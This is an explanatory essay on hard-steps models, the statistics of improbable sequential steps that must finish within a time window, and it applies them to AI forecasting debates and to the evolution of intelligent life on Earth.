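# Hard-steps models and the insights still needed for general AI

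## What is a hard-steps model, and why apply it to AI?

A hard-steps model is a statistical model of an achievement that requires a series of random steps, at least some of which would normally take far longer than the time available. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter introduced it in 1983 to study the timing of intelligent life on Earth, and the economist Robin Hanson later developed it. The model is relevant to AI because forecasters disagree about whether any such steps remain between today's systems and AI that matches human experts in every field.

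Some forecasters base their predictions on computing power. The older method is to project how much computation developers will be able to afford, choose a level that they think would suffice for general AI (often an estimate of what the human brain does), and find the year when the projection reaches that level. Newer versions add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. One example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa of the evaluation organisation METR. It treats growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms as the main drivers, and gives a median date of 2032 for the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development.

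Others hold that ideas are missing, and that trends in computing power can't predict when someone will have them. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that can be used for planning. He has said that human-level AI will take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. Some researchers are backing this kind of view with money. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* lists world models, pure reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and hybrids of neural networks with symbolic rules among the alternatives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects someone to find an architecture that improves on today's as much as today's improved on the one before. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats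 this remark as an admission that general AI needs such a breakthrough. That goes a little further than Altman's words, since a better architecture can exist without being necessary for general AI.

Whether more computing power and data will be enough is "arguably the central disagreement" in the field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The two camps overlap, because Kwa's model also relies on new ideas. It starts with algorithmic efficiency growing fivefold a year, and people had to think of the improvements behind that growth. METR also lists a lack of architectural breakthroughs as part of a "wall" that could make the forecast fail. The dispute is therefore largely about whether progress comes from many small ideas or a few large ones. A steady stream of small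 improvements averages out into a trend that a forecaster can extend. If general AI depends on a few large ideas, the gaps between them may be long and irregular, and the trend may stop without warning.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that general AI needs a new paradigm, but expects laboratories to find one within months of scaling no longer bringing progress, by trying proposals they already have. On that view, the trend remains the best forecast even if today's methods fail. This argument depends on the missing idea being quick to find once people look for it in earnest, which extrapolating a trend cannot establish. A hard-steps model instead assumes that some of the missing ideas are slow to find, and works out what that would imply for when general AI arrives.

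### General AI and insights

General AI here means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human expert. Most of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but definitions vary. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. Sarma and colleagues require only that AI do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Kwa's target is narrower still and covers only AI research and development. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for that event moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

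These differences can outweigh every other factor in a forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A date for one target is therefore poor evidence about another, even when both are called AGI.

An insight is a new idea or method that general AI may require, as opposed to more computing power, data or money. The Median Group, which built a forecasting model out of such insights, defines them as fundamental advances in understanding that allow "improvements in capacity without increase in resources expended" (quoted in the forum post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*). The transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind today's language models, is a standard example, but it also shows that insights and resources are harder to separate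 than this definition suggests. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and by Alexander's account developers spent most of that time scaling the idea up. Getting the benefit of an insight is therefore a separate event from having it, and may involve a separate wait.

### Waiting at a constant rate

The basic unit of the model is a single random wait. Suppose a search has the same chance of success each year it continues. Its rate is that chance per unit of time, and its expected time is the average wait if nothing cuts the search short. The expected time equals one divided by the rate, so a search with a rate of 0.1 per year has an expected time of ten years.

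Individual waits vary widely around that average. If the rate is λ, the chance that the search is still going after time t is e^(−λt). For the ten-year search, about half of all attempts would end within seven years, 37% would still be running after ten, and 14% would still be running after twenty.

Such a wait is memoryless, meaning that the time already spent waiting does not change how much longer the wait is likely to be. If the ten-year search has already failed for twenty years, the chance that it fails for at least another t years is e^(−λ(20+t)) / e^(−λ20) = e^(−λt), the same as at the start. The expected remaining wait is still ten years. Similarly, a player who has thrown a die twenty times without a six still has a one-in-six chance on the next throw.

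*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) describes a search across a mostly flat landscape, where failure today hardly affects the chance of success tomorrow. The model's constant success rate assumes this kind of search, like that of a thief who spins a lock's dials at random. In many other searches, each failure brings success closer, as when the thief crosses off every combination already tried.

Memorylessness also describes only the search itself, so an observer who does not know the success rate can still learn from a long failure that the rate is probably low. Davidson forecasts general AI on this basis, treating each year of research as a trial with an unknown chance of success, so that each year without general AI somewhat lowers the estimate of that chance. A long wait can therefore make success look further away, but it is never a reason to think success is due.

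### A sequence and a window

A hard-steps model puts several such waits in a row, so that work on each step can begin only when the previous one is done. The total time is the sum of the individual waits, which is longer than if the steps could run at once. Two searches with expected times of ten years each take twenty years on average if the second has to wait for the first, and fifteen if both can run at once. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) formally gives each step its own rate, which applies only once the previous step is complete.

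In the model, all the steps must happen within a limited time, called the window. For life on Earth, the window opens when the planet becomes habitable and closes when the ageing Sun makes it too hot.

A step is hard if its expected time is much longer than the window, and easy if its expected time is much shorter. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, illustrates this with an ordinary die. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy if the player has hundreds of throws and hard if there is time for only a dozen. The average wait is 42 throws. A player succeeds more than 99% of the time with 200 throws, and about 24% of the time with twelve. Hardness in this sense depends on the deadline as well as the step, so a problem that demands great ingenuity may still count as easy if the people working on it have long enough.

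Carter's dozen throws are a fairly mild example of a hard step, since the expected time is only three and a half times the window. If a constant-rate step has an expected time of ten windows, the chance of finishing in time is about 10%, and at a hundred windows it is about 1%. For steps this hard, the chance is roughly the window divided by the expected time. A step whose expected time equals the window has a 63% chance and is neither easy nor hard. Hanson and colleagues divide all steps into easy and hard "for convenience", and the simple form of the model leaves out steps in between.

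### Four kinds of step

Not everything that has to happen on the way to a goal is a search. In Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on Hanson's blog, Hanson distinguishes four kinds of step:

- Try-try: repeated search at a constant rate, as when a thief spins the dials of a lock at random until it opens.
- Try-once: one chance and no recovery, as when a solar system forms either with the right kind of planet or without it.
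- Delay: a process of roughly fixed duration, such as the slow rusting of the iron in the early oceans, which kept oxygen from building up in the air.
- Enabling: an outside condition must change first, as when large animals could not evolve until the air held enough oxygen.

Hard steps in Carter's sense are try-try steps with a very long expected time. Delays and waits for enabling conditions also use up part of the window, while a try-once step takes no time but lowers the chance of success. The kinds can be difficult to tell apart in practice. As Hanson points out, a run of many easy try-try steps looks much like a delay. The individual waits average out, so the total is fairly predictable.

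These terms make the disagreement about AI more precise. A forecaster who expects general AI once computing power reaches some level is describing a delay, or a condition that enables the rest. If the forecaster instead expects it only after somebody finds a missing idea, that is a try-try step, and they would have to argue about its expected time. Alexander's position amounts to saying that the next such step is easy. If progress consists of many small ideas, none of which takes long, then the run of easy steps behaves like a delay, and the trend-followers are right to extend their curves even though each advance required an idea.

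### Looking only at the successes

The last part of the model, which statisticians call conditioning on success, is the least intuitive. When a chain contains hard steps, most attempts run out of time. The model excludes those attempts and describes when the steps happened in the attempts that completed every step within the window.

Looking only at successes that came before a deadline can make a task seem much quicker than it usually is. Suppose a thousand players each have twelve throws of a die in which to get two sixes in a row. About 240 will succeed, and they will have needed fewer than seven throws on average. Someone who met only these winners might conclude that two sixes in a row usually take about seven throws, when the true average is 42. The winners' average is lower because the game ended before any slower success could happen. The same selection effect explains the hard-steps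 model's best-known result, that in successful histories the hard steps are evenly spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty.

Cancer is a case where we can count the failures. Hanson and colleagues recount that researchers introduced the same model in 1953 to explain when tumours appear. A cell typically has to acquire six or seven rare mutations, each of which would take much longer than a human lifetime on average, so almost no cell acquires them all. But a human body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. A doctor who studies a tumour sees the descendants of a cell that acquired all the mutations, but also knows about the cells that didn't.

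Anyone who asks how intelligent life arose lives on a planet where all the steps were completed in time, even if most habitable planets never produce such observers. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Humanity's existence is weak evidence that intelligent life was likely to arise on Earth, since observers would find themselves on a successful planet whether such planets were common or extremely rare. Carter therefore treats humans as a random sample from all comparable observers in the universe, not from all habitable planets. It is possible to condition on success with any set of records, but for life on Earth the selection effect makes this the right calculation.

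A hard-steps model needs a sequence of steps, a window in which to complete them, and a reason to condition on success. People who say general AI needs a few more breakthroughs, each building on the last, are assuming such a sequence. There would be a window only if, after some date, nobody could build general AI any more. We would have a reason to condition on success only if we were looking back from a world with general AI, or chose to consider only the futures in which it arrives in time. How much of Carter's reasoning applies to AI depends on which of these three features AI research has.

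## Why are hard steps evenly spaced whatever their difficulty?

Hanson illustrates the result with a person who has one hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trying numbers at random. The first lock has one dial and the last has five, so each lock is ten times harder than the one before it. At these rates, only about one attempt in ten thousand ends with all five locks open. Hanson looks at those successes alone and gives the average time that each lock took:

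| | Expected time with no deadline (hours) | Average time among successes (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Lock 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Lock 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Lock 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Lock 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| Lock 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Left over | | 0.24 |

Lock 5 is ten times harder than lock 4, but when all the locks are opened in time, it takes no longer on average. The time left at the end averages the same length too. Locks 1 and 2 take roughly as long as they would with no deadline. Lock 3, whose expected time equals the window, is neither easy nor hard, and its average is a little below that of the hard locks.

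Hanson posted an early version of this example to a mailing list in 1996 to address an apparent problem with the idea that some steps in evolution were extremely improbable. If a step would take trillions of years on average, it seems odd that it happened on Earth within a few hundred million years of the previous step. The lock example explains the short gap, because the slower attempts ran out of time, as they did for the players who had twelve throws to get two sixes.

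### One hard lock

Suppose there is only one lock, which takes 100 hours to open on average, and the window is still one hour. The chance that it opens in the first minute is about one in 6,000. It has a 99% chance of still being shut after 59 minutes, and if it is, the chance that it opens in the last minute is also about one in 6,000. The successes are therefore spread almost evenly over the hour, and their average time is just under 30 minutes.

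A lock with an expected time of 1,000 hours is about a tenth as likely to open within the hour as one with an expected time of 100 hours, but if it does open, it is still about equally likely to do so in any given minute. The average time among successes is 25.1 minutes for a lock with an expected time of one hour, 29.5 minutes for ten hours and 29.95 minutes for 100 hours. It never goes above 30 minutes, however hard the lock is. Making a hard lock harder therefore lowers its chance of opening within the hour but barely changes the average time among successes.

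Easy locks behave differently because their successes bunch up near the start. A lock with an expected time of six minutes will almost certainly open within the hour, so the deadline excludes hardly any attempts and the average stays at six minutes.

### Several hard steps

For a chain of n steps, write λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ for their rates and t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the waits. The waits do not depend on one another, so the probability density of a particular set of waits, which measures how likely that set is compared with others, is the product of the densities for the separate steps:

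λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × e^(−(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + … + λₙtₙ))

The rates at the front are the same for every set of waits, so only the exponential depends on how the time is divided. In a successful history, no wait can be longer than the window. If every step is hard, the window is much shorter than each step's expected time, so every λt is close to zero and the exponential is close to 1. The density is then roughly λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ whatever the waits are, so every way of dividing the window among the steps and the leftover time is about equally likely. Hanson gives this argument in a technical appendix.

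The approximation is close for the two hardest locks. Their rates are 0.1 and 0.01 per hour, and their waits add up to at most an hour, so the exponential is always between 0.905 and 1. If one successful attempt takes 40 minutes on lock 4 and ten on lock 5, and another takes ten on lock 4 and 40 on lock 5, their densities differ by less than 5%, even though lock 5 is ten times harder than lock 4.

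The n waits and the leftover time divide the window T into n + 1 intervals. Swapping the lengths of any two intervals produces an equally likely division, so every interval has the same average length, T/(n + 1).

The leftover time is part of this symmetry even though nobody is searching for anything during it. When all divisions are equally likely, the dates of the steps are distributed like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. If we bend the line into a circle and mark the place where its ends meet, the circle has n + 1 points, all placed at random, and the mark is no different from the others. The leftover time is the interval just before the mark, so it has the same distribution, and therefore the same average, as the gaps between steps.

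### What the rates do affect

The rates still determine how often anyone succeeds. To get the total chance of success, we add up the density over all the waits that fit into the window. For two steps, the allowed pairs of waits form a triangle with two sides of length T, whose area is T²/2. For n steps, the corresponding volume is T^n/n!, so the chance of success is about

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × T^n / n!

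For locks 4 and 5 alone, this gives 0.1 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.0005, and the exact answer is 0.00048. Dividing the density of the waits by the chance of success gives their density conditional on success, which is n!/T^n because the rates cancel. If lock 5 became a hundred times harder, success would be a hundred times rarer, but the times in successful attempts would look the same.

The chance of success also rises steeply with the length of the window. Doubling the window makes success four times as likely if there are two hard steps, and 64 times as likely if there are six. We can check this rule against how the frequency of cancer changes with age. According to Hanson and colleagues, it has been confirmed that the timing of tumours follows this power law, and researchers sometimes use it to infer how many hard mutations a cancer requires.

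The T^n rule also holds in some less simple models. Hanson and colleagues show that a delay of fixed length just shortens the window, and that a try-once step multiplies the chance of success by a constant. The power of T stays the same in both cases. It also stays the same if we add up the chances over many planets that have the same number of hard steps but very different rates. (Steps whose chance of completion grows faster than in proportion to time do raise the power.)

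The cancellation limits what anyone can learn from the dates of past steps. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, calculated how well different expected times fit a given set of dates, after correcting for the fact that only successes leave observers. As the expected times grow without limit, the fit levels off at a constant above zero. A step that took a quarter of the window is therefore good evidence against an expected time of one-hundredth of the window, but it doesn't help us distinguish an expected time of a hundred windows from one of a trillion. For that we need other kinds of evidence. For instance, a step that happened twice independently is unlikely to be extremely hard.

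### When each step happens

Since the intervals have equal averages, step r of n happens on average at time rT/(n + 1) in a window of length T. With six hard steps, the first happens on average 14% of the way through the window and the last 86% of the way through. Among successes, the chance that all n steps are complete by time t is (t/T)^n.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues trace the results about the end of the chain to Carter's *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983): the power law for its completion and an average leftover time of about T/(n + 1). Hanson's contribution was to show that the intervals between the earlier steps have the same average, however much the steps differ in difficulty. Carter then gave the full distribution for every step in 2007. With a sign corrected, the density of the date t of step r is

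n! × t^(r−1) × (T − t)^(n−r) / ((r−1)! × (n−r)! × T^n)

The factor t^(r−1) is there because r − 1 steps have to happen before t, and (T − t)^(n−r) is there because the other n − r have to happen after it. Carter's paper has (t − T) in place of (T − t), which would give the first, third and fifth of six steps negative probabilities. The averages in the paper are correct despite this slip.

A step's most likely date differs from its average date. The probability density of the last step's date keeps rising until the window closes, so its most likely date is the very end. With six steps, the time left over averages 14% of the window, but it is less than 11% in half of all successful histories, because a minority with a lot of time left raises the average.

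Easy steps change these dates only by using up some of the window. Hanson and colleagues find that each hard step, and the leftover time, averages about (T − E)/(n + 1), where E is the total expected time of the easy steps. In the five-lock example, the first three locks take about 0.285 hours on average in the successes, which leaves 0.715 hours. Divided equally among lock 4, lock 5 and the leftover time, that is about 0.24 hours each. Locks 1 and 2 are slightly quicker than usual in the successes because an attempt that gets through them fast has more time for the hard locks, so it is more likely to succeed.

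### Single histories are ragged

The hard steps are evenly spaced only on average, over many successful histories. In a single history the spacing is usually far from even, because random points on a line tend to leave some large gaps and some very small ones. The table shows this for different numbers of hard steps, with lengths given as percentages of the window and the leftover time counted as one of the intervals.

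| Hard steps | Average interval | Longest interval, on average | Shortest interval, on average | Standard deviation, as a share of the average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 25% | 58% |
| 2 | 33% | 61% | 11% | 71% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 6% | 77% |
| 6 | 14% | 37% | 2% | 87% |

With three hard steps, the longest of the four intervals is typically about eight times as long as the shortest. In half of all successful histories, a single interval takes up more than half the window. At least one interval is shorter than half the average in seven out of eight histories, and shorter than 80% of the average in more than 99% of them. For the five locks, Hanson reports standard deviations of at least 76% of the mean.

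The model therefore predicts an irregular record. Nearly equal gaps would be surprising and would fit better with a series of delays or with long runs of easy steps that behave like delays.

This unevenness also makes it risky to judge a step's difficulty by how long it took. If there are three hard steps, each has a 14% chance of taking less than a twentieth of the window. A gap that short is some evidence that the step was easy, but not strong evidence.

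Carter uses the scatter in the dates to defend the model's constant rates. Rates that change over time would be more realistic, but he thinks the gain in accuracy would hardly be worth the trouble when the dates vary so much. That seems right for modest changes. But if the rates rose a thousandfold during the window, the steps would crowd towards the end, and this would be noticeable despite the scatter.

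### Steps in any order

Suppose instead that work on all the steps can begin at once, without waiting for one another, and that they can finish in any order. Each hard step then has the whole window, and its completion date is about equally likely to fall anywhere in it. The dates are again n random points on a line. Once sorted, they have the same average spacing as before, and the average time left after the last step is also the same.

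Requiring a fixed order is like keeping only those successes in which the steps finished in the right sequence. With n steps there are n! sequences, all about equally likely, so a fixed order makes success n! times rarer. For six steps that is a factor of 720, though Carter describes it as a factor of order one. The fixed order doesn't affect the spacing, because the steps are spaced no more or less regularly in the successes that are kept than in those thrown out. The same is true if only some of the steps depend on others.

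Two searches that each take ten years on average will both be done sooner, on average, if they run side by side than if they run in sequence. But when both happen to finish within one year, the first finishes after about four months on average and the second after about eight, whichever way they run. Running them side by side only makes it about twice as likely that both finish within the year.

Even spacing is therefore no evidence that the steps had to come in a particular order. Dates alone could show that only if we compared several independent successes. If the steps could happen in any order, their sequence would vary between successes, and the hardest step would come first as often as last. With only one history, whether of life on Earth or of a field of research, we need to know how the steps work before we can say that one depended on another.

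### How general is the result?

The derivation uses constant rates, but it only requires that a hard step be about equally likely to finish at any moment in the short time available. Hanson points out in a later blog post, *New Hard Steps Results*, that a rate that is nearly constant at the start of the search is enough, even if it would change later.

*Five Locks* illustrates this by simulating a lock-picker who never tries the same combination twice, so the search is not memoryless. At one combination per second, the five locks take 5, 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 seconds on average, but the lock-picker has only half an hour to open them all. Out of 200 million simulated attempts, 162,767 succeeded. In those, the two hardest locks took 457 and 460 seconds on average, and about 458 seconds were left over. Half an hour is too short for ruling out combinations to help much with either of these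 locks, so the search's memory doesn't affect the spacing.

Hanson notes that the results are similar if the window closes at a random time instead of having a fixed length. Suppose that it closes at a constant rate μ. A hard step with rate λ then has to finish before the window closes, and when it does, its wait averages 1/(λ + μ). Since λ is much smaller than μ, this is very close to 1/μ for every hard step. The leftover time also averages 1/μ, because the closing of the window is memoryless, so the average intervals are again nearly equal. Unlike with a fixed window, successes come disproportionately from windows that stay open for a long time. With n hard steps, the windows in which all of them finish have an average length about n + 1 times that of all windows.

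A more serious objection is that history could have gone differently. The model has a single line of steps leading to the outcome, but there may be many routes to it, most of which nobody will ever know about. The statistician David Aldous argues mathematically in *The great filter, branching histories and unlikely events* (2012) that this objection "has no force". According to Hanson's summary, Aldous replaced the line of steps with a tree of possible paths. At each fork, several processes of differing difficulty run at once, and the first to finish determines which branch history takes. The hard steps along the path history took are still similarly distributed. Aldous also extended the result to steps whose chance of success starts at zero and grows in proportion to time, and warned against relying too heavily on simple models.

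The result holds for a tree for much the same reason as for a single line. If every process at a fork is slow compared with the window, none is likely to finish soon, and whichever finishes first is about equally likely to do so at any time. This reasoning fails if one of the processes is fast and leads to a dead end. Suppose a hard step has an expected time of a hundred windows, but something else permanently blocks the path after a twentieth of a window on average. In the rare histories where the hard step comes first, it will have taken about a twentieth of the window, however many other hard steps there are. Hanson and colleagues describe such a case, in which life on a planet dies out unless it achieves some development early on. They treat it as a delay followed by a try-once step, which leaves the remaining hard steps evenly spaced over the rest of the window.

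## What did the model find about the evolution of intelligence?

Carter's argument begins with a coincidence between two apparently unrelated lengths of time. His 1983 paper put the time evolution had taken on Earth at about 4 billion years. The Sun can keep a planet like Earth habitable for about 10 billion years, while it burns hydrogen steadily. The first figure depends on mutation and natural selection, and the second on gravity and nuclear physics, so they could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand or a million. Yet intelligence appeared when the Sun was about halfway through its life.

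Carter considered three possibilities for how long evolution typically needs to produce a scientific civilisation. If it needs much less time than the Sun provides, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth, and Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for so long a delay. If it needs about as much time as the Sun provides, the match is also an unexplained coincidence. If it needs much more, nearly all planets run out of time, and observers exist only on the exceptions. On those planets, intelligence has to appear before their star burns out, but there is no reason to expect it very early in the available time. Carter chose the third possibility and concluded that civilisations like ours are very rare.

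A rough calculation in the same paper suggests why evolution might depend on slow, random steps. If natural selection had pushed steadily towards the present outcome, evolution could have reached it tens of thousands of times faster. But selection follows local conditions, which keep changing (some animals moved from the sea to the land and back again). A lineage therefore makes a particular advance only when conditions happen to favour it, and the model represents this by giving each step a constant rate.

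The number of hard steps can be estimated from the time left over. On average, n hard steps leave 1/(n + 1) of the window unused. About half of it was left, so Carter estimated one or two hard steps, and suggested the genetic code and the final breakthrough in brain development as candidates. Carter had expected dozens, because the fossil record seemed to show an important advance, such as the placenta, every hundred million years or so. Either the climate would make Earth uninhabitable long before the Sun burned out, or most of these advances were easy or unnecessary. Carter leaned towards thinking them unnecessary, since egg-laying animals might have built a civilisation too.

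### From two steps to six

Later climate research pointed to the shorter window. The ageing Sun may make Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years. In 2007 Carter therefore cut the window from 10 billion years to about 6 billion, of which five-sixths had passed. With five hard steps, the last comes on average exactly five-sixths of the way through. Dates vary so much around the average that Carter accepted anything from four to eight, and preferred five if life began on Earth or six if it began on Mars. The six-step list takes its four middle entries from the palaeontologist Schopf:

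| Proposed hard step | Date (billion years ago) |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | Too early to date |
| Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis | 3.5 |
| Eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus | 2.5 (certainly by 1.8) |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.2 |
| Large multicellular animals | 0.6 |
| Civilisation | Now |

With the earlier date for eukaryotes, the gaps between the dated steps range from 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, close to the billion years that remain. With the later date, the first gap is 1.7 billion years and the other three are 0.6 billion each. Either pattern is consistent with the model.

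Others reached similar numbers. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, estimated fewer than ten hard steps, with a best guess of four. Hanson calculated in 1998 that with seven steps, only 21% of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did. That corresponds to Earth having used 80% of its window (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Earth would then be somewhat early, but not early enough to rule out seven steps.

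Researchers agree less about which steps were hard. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) compared eight published lists of hard steps. Merging similar entries left thirteen candidates, of which only the origin of life and the origin of humans were on every list. Eukaryotic cells were on six, photosynthesis that releases oxygen on five, and complex multicellular life on four. Candidates usually have to be events that seem to have happened only once. Eyes don't qualify, because they evolved independently about 40 times.

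### How little one date can settle

If all k hard steps are completed within the window, the chance that they are done by a fraction x of it is x^k, so the probability density of finishing at exactly x is k × x^(k−1). Mills and colleagues estimate that humans appeared 4.6 billion years into a window of about 5.6 billion years, so x is 0.82. The table shows how well different numbers of steps fit that date, with the best fit in each column set to 1. The middle column instead uses Carter's original estimate that half the window had passed.

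| Hard steps | Half the window used | 82% of the window used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.001 | 0.41 |

With the shorter window, five steps fit best, but only about 1.4 times as well as two or ten. If two, five and ten steps started out equally likely, their probabilities would become 29%, 41% and 30%. The date is better evidence against very large numbers of steps, since twenty fit only a fifth as well as five.

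The estimate is also sensitive to when Earth becomes uninhabitable, which Mills and colleagues put at 1 billion years from now, give or take half a billion. The best fit is ten steps if half a billion years remain and four if 1.5 billion remain. Some climate models give as much as 1.9 billion years, which would lower the best fit to three steps.

The multistage model of cancer uses the same mathematics. Researchers can measure how steeply cancer rates rise with age across large populations, but for the evolution of intelligence they have only one arrival time, Earth's.

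The dates of the earlier steps add some information, but only after researchers decide which events to count. Hanson and Watson both proposed even spacing as a test of whether an event was a hard step. If researchers use spacing to choose the events, their spacing is no longer independent evidence for the model.

### Why an early start for life proves little

Finding life on Earth does not show that it arises easily, because we could only have evolved on a planet where it arose. Carter compares this to a farmer who sets a trap to find out whether mice or rats are eating the wheat. The trap catches a mouse but could not have caught a rat, so the farmer has learned nothing about which animal is to blame.

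The oldest fossils are 3.7 billion years old and formed about 700 million years after the oceans did. This early start is weaker evidence than it seems that life starts quickly wherever it can. If evolution always needs 3.7 billion years to get from the first life to humans, and Earth will be habitable for another 0.9 billion, then life had to start at least 2.8 billion years ago for humans to evolve while Earth was still habitable.

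This example comes from *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025), which calculates how strongly the date favours a fast origin over a slow one after allowing for this selection effect. For these dates, the odds are at least the length of the window divided by twice the time before the first evidence of life. The oldest fossils give odds of about 4 to 1 for a fast origin, and traces of carbon from 4.1 billion years ago give 9 to 1. A recent study put the last common ancestor of all living things at 4.2 billion years ago. If that is right, the odds are 13 to 1, just above the usual threshold for strong evidence.

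Kipping's calculation treats everything between the first life and intelligence as a single step. With two hard steps in total, the first would happen within 204 million years in only 7.5% of successful histories. An easy first step would almost certainly happen that quickly, which gives the odds of 13 to 1 in favour of an easy origin. With five hard steps, the first would happen that early in 18% of successful histories, so the odds fall to less than 6 to 1. That is still moderate evidence that life starts easily, but it relies on a single recent date. Kipping also points out that an easy origin would not show that life is common, because planets with Earth's conditions may be rare.

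*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects Carter's argument altogether and puts the probability of a fast origin above 91%, assuming that fast and slow were equally likely to begin with. Its reasoning is that we should assess the evidence from the standpoint of the time before life began, when Earth was one lifeless planet among many. The selection effect remains, however, since we are considering Earth because life later arose on it and led to us.

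### Catastrophes that undo steps

A hard step can also be quick. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, added to the model catastrophes that can undo completed steps. One version has six hard steps, each expected to take a thousand times as long as the window, and a catastrophe sends life back to the beginning unless life has completed the third step. When catastrophes are frequent, the first three steps happen very close together in the successful histories.

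The reason is the same as for a hard step that competes with a fast dead end. In the histories that succeed, the second and third steps had to come before the next catastrophe. If a window has a hundred catastrophes on average, each of those two steps typically took about 1% of the window, or 56 million years on Earth. The remaining three steps are then evenly spaced over the rest of the window. The dates look much like those of a model with only four hard steps, so anyone who estimated the number of hard steps from the leftover time would miss two of the six.

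Watson had argued that the first replicating molecules, chromosomes and the genetic code couldn't all have been hard steps, because all three appeared within a few hundred million years. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall show that they could have been, if early life was fragile until it had all of them. Hanson had argued that hard steps should be evenly spaced, so only one or two could fit in the last 500 million years. That limit also fails if complex life is more vulnerable than simple life, because each hard step then tends to come sooner after the one before. Several changes in that period, such as land plants, land vertebrates, larger brains and language, might have been hard. This isn't evidence that there were more hard steps, but it means that a cluster of events can't rule them out.

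Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also tested whether catastrophes could explain the late arrival of intelligence without any hard steps. Some astronomers have suggested that gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from space, kept setting life back until they became less frequent. In the simulation, each of five steps takes a tenth of the window on average, and without catastrophes all five are complete within the window 97% of the time. Catastrophes delay the steps they can undo, but the others happen early. Gamma-ray bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, so if this explanation were right, the steps that took place in the oceans should have happened early. But eukaryotes took well over a billion years to appear there, and complex animals took about another billion. Any alternative to Carter's model has to explain these slow intermediate steps as well as the late arrival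 of intelligence.

### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues' explanation also covers the intermediate steps. They propose that there were no hard steps, and that each major development had to wait until Earth's surface became suitable for it. In 1983, Carter had found it hard to think of a reason for this kind of delay.

The main example is oxygen. The air held almost none until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's level. The air did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. Fire needs even more, about 88% of today's level. Animals and eukaryotic cells need much less oxygen, but neither could have evolved in the original atmosphere. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen may itself not have been possible until the oceans cooled or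 more land formed.

Mills and colleagues also need to explain why the major developments seem to have happened only once, since researchers have taken this as a sign that they were improbable. One explanation is that other instances went extinct. Plants and algae inherited photosynthesis from an ancient cell that absorbed a cyanobacterium, which biologists long thought had happened only once. They then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired its own photosynthetic bodies in the same way, only about 100 million years ago. There are just three known photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If a group that small had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never know it had existed.

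Another explanation is that the first arrival prevented any others. The first bacteria to release oxygen may have outcompeted later ones before those became efficient. Life may have made a second origin impossible by producing oxygen that destroyed the chemical conditions in which it began.

If oxygen was a fixed delay, very little of the late arrival of humans is left for hard steps to explain. The window for humans would have opened 400 million years ago and would last about 1.4 billion years, so 29% of it has passed. The formula above then favours one hard step over any larger number, and the date of humans' arrival would not be surprising even if there were no hard steps.

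Carter had answered this objection in 2007 by arguing that living things produced the oxygen. Cyanobacteria released it, and later organisms helped it build up by burying carbon that would otherwise have combined with it. If those organisms resulted from hard steps, so did the wait for oxygen. Mills and colleagues respond that once oxygen-releasing photosynthesis existed, oxygen was bound to rise eventually, and that this kind of photosynthesis may not have been improbable. They accept that if the rise in oxygen was unlikely, a version of the hard-steps model survives, with geological steps in place of biological ones.

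In a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that any one of the known developments might have been delayed until conditions were right. But he thinks that without hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps between them to be roughly equal and about as long as the time Earth has left. Mills and colleagues themselves find that the gaps between the five most popular candidates average 0.84 billion years, with the longest only two or three times the shortest.

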